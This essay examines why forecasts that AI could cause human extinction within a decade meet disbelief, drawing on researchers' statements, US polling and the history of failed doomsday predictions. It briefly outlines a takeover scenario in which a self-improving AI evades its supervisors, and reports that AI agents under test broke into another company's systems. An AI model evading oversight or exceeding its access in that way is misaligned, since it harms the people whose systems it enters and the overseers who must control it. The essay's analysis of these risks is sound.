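# Why near-term forecasts of AI extinction meet disbelief, and what communication research says about it

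## What a near-term extinction forecast claims

An extinction forecast is a stated probability that all humans will die from a given cause by a given date. Researchers have made such forecasts for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids. In recent years, some people who work on artificial intelligence have made them for AI, often covering ten years or less. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies present AI systems, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts it above 50%. Many listeners reject such figures, and many who accept them do nothing about them, though by September 2026 most Americans in polls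 saw at least a moderate risk. Judging whether the doubters are right first requires knowing what the forecasters claim, because retellings easily change it.

### The statements of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the early stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced his posts on X. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

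Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system do what people intend. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote in a post that CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at every mental task. In a follow-up, which Hindustan Times printed in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

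The figure is Hubinger's own, and Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic has not officially assigned any such probability. In its August 2026 safety assessment, the company saw a low risk that highly capable AI would carry out automated research leading to catastrophic harm, though it was less confident than before (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*). Coxon also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Neither man would therefore dispute the experience of someone who tries a chatbot and finds it harmless.

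### The reasoning behind the forecasts

The argument is roughly that AI systems already do some of the work of building better ones, and if their share grows, each generation could help produce the next one faster, until progress outruns the people who supervise it. Nobody has an established method for making a system much smarter than its makers do what they intend. As Soares explained to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, engineers run a process that adjusts something like a trillion numbers until the system performs well, so when it misbehaves they have no faulty line of code to find and correct. Developers also compete, and each expects a rival to go ahead if it stops. A system with its own goals and more ability than its supervisors might evade them, set up the machinery it needs to run without people, and remake the planet for its own purposes. People would die because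 the planet had become uninhabitable, even if the system did not hate them.

Some of this has support from inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay of 6 September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Financial Express reports that he also thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. There is also some evidence that developers can lose control of current systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in is evidence about oversight, but it leaves open the much larger claim that a future system could kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judged that even the best-known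 book-length version of the argument depends on unresolved questions.

A forecaster who accepts this outline still has to assign a probability to each step. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives a 50% chance to superintelligence arriving within the ten years, a 40% chance to people losing control of it if it arrives, and a 50% chance to everyone dying within that period if they lose control. Multiplying these gives 10%. A colleague who gives 20% to the first step and 70% to each of the others also ends up at about 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the total while disagreeing about every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about AI for two decades, makes this one of his complaints against "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*,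 collects his objections.

### Four distinctions

Listeners who hear the claims of Coxon, Hubinger and Soares meet two others in the same conversations. One is the title of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It has two endings, one in which AI systems kill humanity and another in which developers slow down and people keep control.

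| Claim | Event | Probability | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | "could", no figure | none stated | end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | more than 10% | none stated | within ten years, so by September 2036 |
| Soares | AI kills everyone | more than 50% | none stated | within ten years |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | everyone dies | none in the title; Soares calls it "the most likely outcome" | somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | none |
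| "AI 2027" | extinction in one ending only | no figure for either ending | the choices that the characters make | superhuman AI in 2027, extinction in 2030 |

**Extinction and lesser catastrophe.** Forecasting studies often define a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive. In a population of about eight billion, that is over 800 million deaths, which would be the worst event in recorded history but could still leave seven billion survivors. Public statements often do not separate the two. Samuel Marks, who leads work on the oversight of AI systems at Anthropic, joined the exchange in September to say that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Coxon later told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, which is a claim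 about who is in charge rather than how many people are alive. The campaign group PauseAI warns that the people on its *List of p(doom) values* define doom differently, so it may include a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen or a social collapse after a cyberattack. Since extinction is only one of the outcomes these broader terms cover, its probability cannot be higher than the figure for the whole category, and it may be a good deal lower.

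Someone who gives an event a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, he would be giving odds of nine to one that humanity survives, and a reader still alive in 2037 would have seen the outcome he thought more likely. But he said "more than" 10%, which makes 10% his minimum, and he gave no maximum. Maxwell's headline left out "more than" and so presented the minimum as a point estimate. A 10% risk over ten years would average a little over 1% a year, but Hubinger thinks the risk is low now and expects it to come from systems that nobody has built yet.

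Soares, by contrast, puts the chance of disaster at more than 50%, so he does expect it. He said on a podcast that "we probably don't have a decade on the clock", as Mint reported in *'I don't save for retirement now'*. He also said that he does not think extinction is inevitable. The two statements are compatible, since his estimate already has to account for the chance that governments step in. Coxon's "could" is weaker than either man's number, and his sentence partly reports what his colleagues believe.

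**A conditional claim and an unconditional one.** The book's title begins with "if". Its full thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes, covers superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", and the authors go on to say that people can still prevent its creation. Nothing in that sentence gives the chance that anybody builds such a thing, or a year. To get from the book's claim to an extinction forecast one has to multiply:

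P(extinction by the date) = P(superintelligence is built in time) × P(extinction by the date, if it is built)

The formula leaves out any way for AI to kill everyone without superintelligence. Two readers could both be 95% sure of the second term, and so both accept the title of the book, but disagree about whether somebody will build superintelligence soon enough. If one thinks that 60% likely and the other 5%, their overall forecasts are 57% and under 5%. Soares's overall forecast is more than 50%, so he must think it more likely than not that companies will build superintelligence well within ten years. His number is therefore in large part a forecast about the speed of technology and the behaviour of governments.

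The LessWrong post recommends that people state two figures separately, one for superintelligence built soon with present techniques and one for all things considered. A commenter there objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, which may be safer, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger. The objection seems fair, but it is a reason to be careful about which condition is meant, and stating the figures separately makes that easier to see. Hubinger gave his figure without a condition. When Maxwell summarised it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", she added one, which made the claim milder. His figure already accounts for whatever safeguards he expects.

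**The date of advanced AI and the date of disaster.** "AI 2027" is named for the year in which, in its story, AI systems overtake people at AI research. Extinction comes in 2030, and in only one of the story's endings. The authors have since moved their dates. A listener could mistake 2027 for the predicted end of the world, and Coxon's remarks can be misread the same way. He told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time", the period in which companies make the decisions that settle what follows. A fatal decision made in 2027 could take years to have its effect.

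A forecast's deadline can also change when others report it. "Within the next decade", said in September 2026, means by September 2036, while "the end of the decade" means 2029 or 2030. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed to Anthropic's researchers an estimate of more than 10% for extinction "this decade". It combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, which cut about six years from the deadline and produced a forecast that neither man made. The body of the article reported the estimate correctly.

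### Base rates, calibration and superforecasters

Arguments about whether to believe such figures use a few terms from the study of forecasting. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. If a river has flooded a town in 5 of the last 100 winters, the base rate is 5%, which is a sensible first guess for next winter. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the rate depends on which class someone chooses. Counting only winters with heavy snow in the hills might raise it to 20%. AI has never caused human extinction, so anyone who wants a base rate for it must choose a wider class, such as past predictions of doom, new technologies, or species that met a more capable competitor. These classes give very different rates. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the lack of past cases is a reason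 to state no number at all.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster has said "10% chance of rain" on 100 days and it rained on about ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rained on thirty, her forecasts were too low. A single day cannot show whether she is well calibrated, because rain after a 10% forecast is unusual but consistent with it. Extinction is also a single event, and nobody would be left to score a forecaster who had set the chance too low. One can check Hubinger's calibration on other questions, such as when AI systems will reach a given ability, and ask how far that skill carries over to extinction.

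A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in the 2010s. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a head of government leaving office before a set date, and the organisers scored each answer against the outcome. In a simple version of the scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25. The organisers gave the title to the small group with the lowest penalties over many questions. Most of those questions closed within about a year, so it is uncertain how well the record predicts accuracy on an unprecedented event ten years away.

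### What a sceptic may doubt

People who say they do not believe the forecasts may mean any of five things, and evidence that addresses one may not address the others.

Some people doubt that AI could cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times reports one such argument from optimists, that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, and that people could stop the most dangerous attempts. If that were true of every future system, the probability of extinction would be close to zero whatever the date. The argument is weaker if people have handed factories and laboratories over to machines, or if a system can persuade or pay people to work for it.

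A person can accept all of that and still doubt the probability. They may say that AI could kill everyone but put the chance at one in a thousand, a hundredth of Hubinger's lower bound. Optimists in the same article support a low figure by pointing to earlier alarms, including those about nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where people and governments adjusted as problems emerged.

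Others doubt the date. They may expect machines to surpass people eventually but see little sign of it in the systems now on sale. When Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, pressed Soares on the shortcomings of current AI, Soares replied that horses watching the first cars could have listed many things that cars could not yet do. The comparison is a reason not to treat today's limits as permanent, but it doesn't support the ten-year forecast, because it doesn't show how soon AI might overcome them.

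A fourth group doubts the speaker's motives. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Jon Bateman told Soares he thought more people see the companies' talk of superhuman machines as a story for investors than take it at face value. A bad motive does not refute the forecast, but it matters to listeners who cannot check the reasoning themselves and must decide how much to trust the speaker.

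The last doubt is about the need to act. People insure their homes against fires they think very unlikely, and by the same reasoning a 10% chance of extinction, or even 1%, would seem to justify a great deal of effort. But a listener may accept the number and still think the proposed remedies would fail, or that slowing down would give control of the technology to someone worse. The forecasters also differ on what to do. Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems. Coxon has called for coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Hubinger, who endorsed Coxon's warning, wrote in the same post that he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

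## What the public believes, and how the question changes the answer

In mid-September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. About three months earlier, the online magazine The Argument had polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

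A campaigner could cite the first poll as evidence that the public believes the extinction forecasts, and a critic could cite the second as evidence that it doesn't. The two polls touch on several separate things, including whether people think an event could happen, how likely they think it is, how much they worry about it, and how high they rank it among the problems they want governments to deal with. Someone in San Francisco may be certain that an earthquake could destroy their house, think it unlikely this year, seldom worry about it, and vote on the basis of rents. These views are consistent, but the same person would look like a believer or a sceptic depending on which question a pollster asked.

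### Possibility and probability

Few Americans seem to think that AI could never cause human extinction. On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that it would happen by 2100. It estimated that 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Ten hypothetical respondents who answered 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80% would produce almost the same three figures. A headline writer could pick any of them, but the mean is probably the most misleading because a few very high answers pull it upwards.

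Two months earlier, the same organisation had asked people to answer in words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of the population chose "not at all likely". The deadlines may explain some of the difference, because the earlier questions covered the next 10 and 50 years and the later one ran to 2100. But "not at all likely" is also the natural choice on a verbal scale for someone who thinks the chance is 1%, so polls with verbal scales make flat disbelief look more common than it is.

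They can also exaggerate belief. Besides the polls for Politico and The Argument, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey for Yahoo News in which YouGov asked about AI destroying humanity. Ipsos ran the newest poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results.

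| Poll | Dates | US sample | Answer counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "somewhat" or "very" likely | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | likely | 27% | Jain |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | at least a moderate risk | 63% | The Express Tribune |
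| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | significant risk or almost certain | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, about half of them for some questions | high risk | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

Much of the spread comes from which answers the pollsters counted. Without the people who chose "moderate", Politico's figure falls to 37%, close to the 33% Ipsos found a month later with a different kind of sample. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain. YouGov surveyed adults and The Argument surveyed registered voters, eight months apart, but someone could also easily answer "somewhat likely" while putting the probability well below 50%.

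A respondent who agrees with Hubinger, whose warning made international news, would put the chance of extinction a little above 10%. She could honestly tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate, or even significant, and would join the 63%. But if The Argument asked her whether extinction was likely, she would have to say no, and would count among the 73% who did not call it likely.

### Worry

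The highest figure of the autumn came from a question about concern. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could pose a threat to human survival, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Six months earlier, between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) had asked 1,099 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 45% in all.

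The 28-point gap between the two polls has at least three possible sources. Events in those six months, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, may have changed opinion. Quinnipiac's wording was also milder, since something that could pose a threat need not end in extinction. And YouGov let people answer "not sure", which 18% did. Nobody can tell from these two polls how much each contributed.

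YouGov has asked its own question several times, so the wording, at least, is the same across those polls. In April 2023, 46% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the share had dropped to 36% of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024. By spring 2026 it was 45%, nearly back to its April 2023 level. On this measure, concern has not grown steadily since ChatGPT appeared.

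It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are concerned about extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents to YouGov's question might be reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or a mixture. A person who gives extinction a one in a thousand chance can reasonably be "very concerned" about it, because it would kill everyone. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately, in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults, how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all (68% that June), and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, so active worry about extinction can hardly have been more common.

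Daily worry may well be higher now. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on interviews with American adults in late June, found that general concern about AI had risen over the years and that worry about jobs was also rising. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is closer to what Soares and Hubinger fear, but it also includes harms short of extinction.

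People do not seem to have extinction in mind when a pollster asks about AI risk in general. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults how risky AI would be for society and for themselves. Of these, 48.6% chose one of the two highest risk ratings for society, and 24.1% did so for themselves. Human extinction would kill the respondents too, so people who were thinking of it should have given similar answers to both questions. The gap suggests that they were thinking of harms that affect only some people, such as unemployment or fraud, or that they see even the worst outcome as remote from their own lives.

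### Priority

When people have to choose between concerns, few choose AI. Only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named it as one of their two top issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters thought so without ranking AI as important, which leaves only about 2% who held both views. That figure is rough because of rounding, but it implies that most of the 6% who named AI did not expect it to cause extinction. They presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

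Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. He expects opinion to move quickly after that, and compares it to the backlash after the end of Roe v. Wade, which earlier polls had not predicted. That is plausible, but the question also let voters choose only two issues. A voter who chose prices and health care could not choose AI, even if it ranked third. Some voters may also doubt that their vote influences what AI companies do.

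Even among the harms AI might cause, extinction ranks low in public concern. In Ipsos's October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to decide things without AI, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came last, at 33%. YouGov found a similar pattern in the spring, when 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 45% about the replacement of jobs, and 18% about the end of the human race.

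More people support action on AI when a question doesn't make them give anything up. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities showed people a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, while 31% wanted it to continue. YouGov found 75% in favour of more regulation. None of these questions required a trade-off, so the results are compatible with the 6%. Many voters would sign a petition on AI, but they might still elect a candidate who talked about rents instead.

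SmarterArticles makes a similar point about behaviour. In the Yahoo News poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But continuing to use a chatbot is weak evidence of disbelief. One customer quitting would not noticeably slow the industry, and even Coxon and Hubinger think present models pose little danger to humanity. In 2023, YouGov also found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

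### Asking without mentioning AI

Every question about belief so far mentioned both AI and human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that raises awareness of extinction risks, uses a question that doesn't mention AI. It asks people to list three events, the most probable first, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who writes AI, robots or computers anywhere on the list counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count. For each survey, it recruits about 300 US adults who speak fluent English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

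In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 7% of them named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the most recent survey, taken after the summer of 2026. With 300 people, chance alone can move such a figure by about five points either way. If the samples were random, the latest rise of ten points would have a margin of about seven, so the true rise would probably be between 3 and 17 points. But the samples are not random, and people who take online studies for money may hear more about AI than others do. The observatory calls the method rough and attaches little meaning to the 34% alone. It puts more trust in the increase, which it tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and to the summer's news of agents that escaped control.

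The method measures whether AI comes to mind as a possible cause. Someone who writes down nuclear war, climate change and AI may think all three very improbable, and AI the least probable. The 34% therefore belongs with the figures on possibility, and neither it nor Politico's 63% can be used to correct the other.

In Britain, an open question produced a lower figure for AI than a list did. Rethink Priorities put a nearly identical open question to 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and estimated that 9% of the population would name AI. When YouGov showed Britons a list of causes in 2023 and let them tick up to three, about 17% ticked AI. Climate change got 58% on the open question and 38% on the list, partly because nearly everyone filled all three blanks in the open survey, whereas YouGov's respondents ticked about two causes each. That difference should have raised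 the open figure for AI too, yet it was lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, and that others think of it but are afraid of looking silly. The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier found 11% in the Netherlands with its open question.

The American figures do not follow the same pattern. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adults to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose AI. Four months later, 24% of the observatory's American sample named AI without seeing a list. The comparison is loose because the samples and the number of answers people gave differed, but offering a list does not always raise the figure. How many causes people can pick also matters. When Rethink Priorities allowed Americans only one in April 2023, 4% picked AI and 42% picked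 nuclear war.

### The public and a smaller disaster

If so many Americans think AI may well destroy humanity, they should think a smaller disaster at least as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP and puts some of the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round of questions that ran from 19 May to 10 June. For one question, participants estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

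An AI system that kills everyone also kills at least 50 people, so extinction by a given date cannot be more likely than AI killing at least 50 people by that date. If the 53% in the Yahoo News poll meant that extinction by 2050 was more likely than not, they would also have to put the chance of at least 50 deaths above one half, and the public's median estimate for that smaller event would be over 50%. The median was 35%, so either those respondents meant something else, the two surveys reached different kinds of people, or some people hold inconsistent beliefs.

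YouGov's question sets no deadline, which explains part of the difference. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2150 can call extinction likely and still think the next 24 years fairly safe. The time frame can change answers considerably. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The wording of the scale also matters. If some respondents use "somewhat likely" for anything from 15% upwards, the results don't conflict with a median of 35% for the smaller event.

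Survey researchers also worry that some respondents agree with whatever they hear. YouGov's 2023 survey helps test this because it asked about nine possible causes of extinction in the same way. Of its respondents, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% thought so of an act of God, 44% of AI and 25% of an alien invasion. Only one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were not that concerned about any. Respondents were therefore distinguishing between the causes, and simple agreement cannot explain the whole 44%. But the 25% figure for an alien invasion suggests that a sizeable minority will call something "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

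Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because AI is a technology. The difference is small enough to be chance, and perhaps AI is the only technology most people think of. Respondents may also react to a vivid word without working out what it includes. YouGov asked the later question near the end of a long series about AI, after items on deepfakes, surveillance and harmful weapons, which may have made respondents gloomier.

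Some answers may express a general attitude to AI, or to the politicians who defend it, more than a belief about extinction. The best evidence is a political shift reported in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups saw the same progress in AI over those three years, but in that time a Republican president took up the industry's cause and called the warnings a hoax. In the October poll by Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Party loyalty may have raised the liberal figure or kept the conservative one from rising, but the polls cannot show which.

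An April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities provides a little evidence against the idea that people exaggerate their fears. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. People who hide an embarrassing opinion often attribute it to others, so such guesses can reveal how far the direct answers are distorted. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said they held the view themselves. People may therefore have understated their fears, or they may simply have misjudged other Americans.

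Differences between samples are another possible cause, and they matter most for LEAP. People who agree to give probabilities for a long series of detailed questions may think harder than people who take an online poll, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. Samples cannot explain everything, since Rethink Priorities got 4%, 9% and 22% from the same people by changing the question. I can't confidently give each cause a percentage, but the lack of a deadline and the vague wording are enough to reconcile the results without assuming that anyone answered insincerely.

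The comparison also shows that when asked about a specific event by a specific date, the typical member of the public was much more sceptical than the typical expert, so the public is not simply more frightened than the specialists. The experts' estimates fall steeply for larger disasters. They put the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from faults in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may not be what people think of when they hear about dangerous AI.

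### Which doubts the answers show

Of the five doubts a sceptic may have, the doubt that AI could cause extinction at all has the least support. In 2023, only 13% put the chance at exactly zero, and the share who think of AI without prompting has risen since.

Doubt about the probability is harder to interpret because the survey and Hubinger used different deadlines. Half the public in that survey gave a chance of 15% or more by 2100, while Hubinger's minimum is 10% by 2036. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, a 15% chance is about 2% per decade. Few people will have spread it evenly, and those who expect more powerful AI later would put less of the risk in the first ten years. On that reading, the typical respondent in 2023 accepted a serious risk within the century, but their estimate for a short horizon was well below Hubinger's.

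In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, 22% of respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so within 10. More than half of those who took the longer-term risk seriously therefore did not think extinction even moderately likely in the next decade. This is the clearest sign of doubt about the date, but the survey is three and a half years old and predates the agents' break-in and the resignations of 2026. The questions behind the large majorities of autumn 2026, as reported, included no such deadline, so those majorities are not evidence that Americans now accept a forecast of extinction within ten years.

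In Politico's poll, a minority of 26% distrusted AI leaders' motives and took their warnings for marketing. Most people favour more regulation, and more people would pause AI development than continue it, but they don't treat the issue as a priority. A voter who wants tighter control of AI companies but thinks the danger lies beyond the next few elections has little reason to put it ahead of immediate concerns such as rent.

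## The argument from past predictions of catastrophe that failed

Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone within ten years answer that they have heard this sort of thing before and are still alive. Within days of Coxon's resignation, commentators were giving that answer in print. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People have made many confident predictions of catastrophe, and the predictions failed.
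2. The AI extinction forecast is the same kind of prediction.
3. Therefore it will probably fail too.

A sceptic who argues from past failed predictions doesn't have to find a mistake in the reasoning about superintelligence, so the argument suits listeners who can't check that reasoning. But its conclusion depends on how many of the old predictions really failed, and on how much they resemble the forecast of AI extinction.

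### The argument in use

John Mueller, a political scientist, has argued for decades that governments exaggerate the threats they face. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compared the 10% figure with a century of warnings about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of life as people knew it was close and unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was heading for a nuclear war nobody could prevent. Mueller finds the AI forecasters more "cagey" than Morgenthau, because they can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity survives the next decade.

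*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial published three days after Coxon resigned, opens with his warning and two older quotations. It quotes Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich as saying in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. It also cites President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. The editorial board wrote that it would worry about Coxon's prediction if it hadn't heard countless others from "experts".

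These four statements are less alike than the editorial suggests. Ehrlich predicted famine and Carter an oil shortage, and neither quotation mentions extinction. Thunberg's does, but it sets a five-year deadline for giving up fossil fuels and gives no date for the extinction that would follow. The deadline passed in 2023, and people still burn fossil fuels. Her statement may well be wrong, but the passage of time has not yet disproved it the way it disproved Ehrlich's.

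Commentators were comparing people who forecast extinction to earlier prophets long before AI was a concern. In 1960 Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced the physicist Heinz von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". The magazine noted that, unlike earlier prophets, he supported his forecast with equations.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed.

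Under ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year and always takes the same time to double. Von Foerster and his two colleagues thought that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, because people communicate and cooperate. A larger population is then better at protecting its members, so its percentage growth rate rises with its numbers. With N for the number of people and t for the year, a slightly simplified version of their equation is

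dN/dt = aN², which gives N = K / (t₀ − t)

where a and K are constants and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. The three researchers fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They got about 179 billion for K and 2026.87 for t₀, give or take five and a half years. On this curve a population always needs half the remaining time to double. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the following one 17 and the one after that 8, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit in before the end of 2026. The formula gives roughly 18 billion people ten years before the end and 179 billion one year before. On the day itself about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to KOSMO's *Freitag, der 13* (2026).

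SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that world population stayed close to the equation's predictions until about 1993. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in Science this autumn that the equation had been more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low (Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises his essay). A sceptic who dismissed the paper in 1975 because doomsday predictions always fail would have been right about the doomsday, but the demographers he preferred would have given him less accurate population figures.

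The forecast failed because the main source of population growth could run out. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Tiroler Tageszeitung in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that most of the growth of recent centuries came from a fall in deaths, above all among children. Once few children were dying, little more growth could come from that source, and there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. People had also begun to want smaller families. Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, points out that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, so the paper described the trend correctly just as it was ending.

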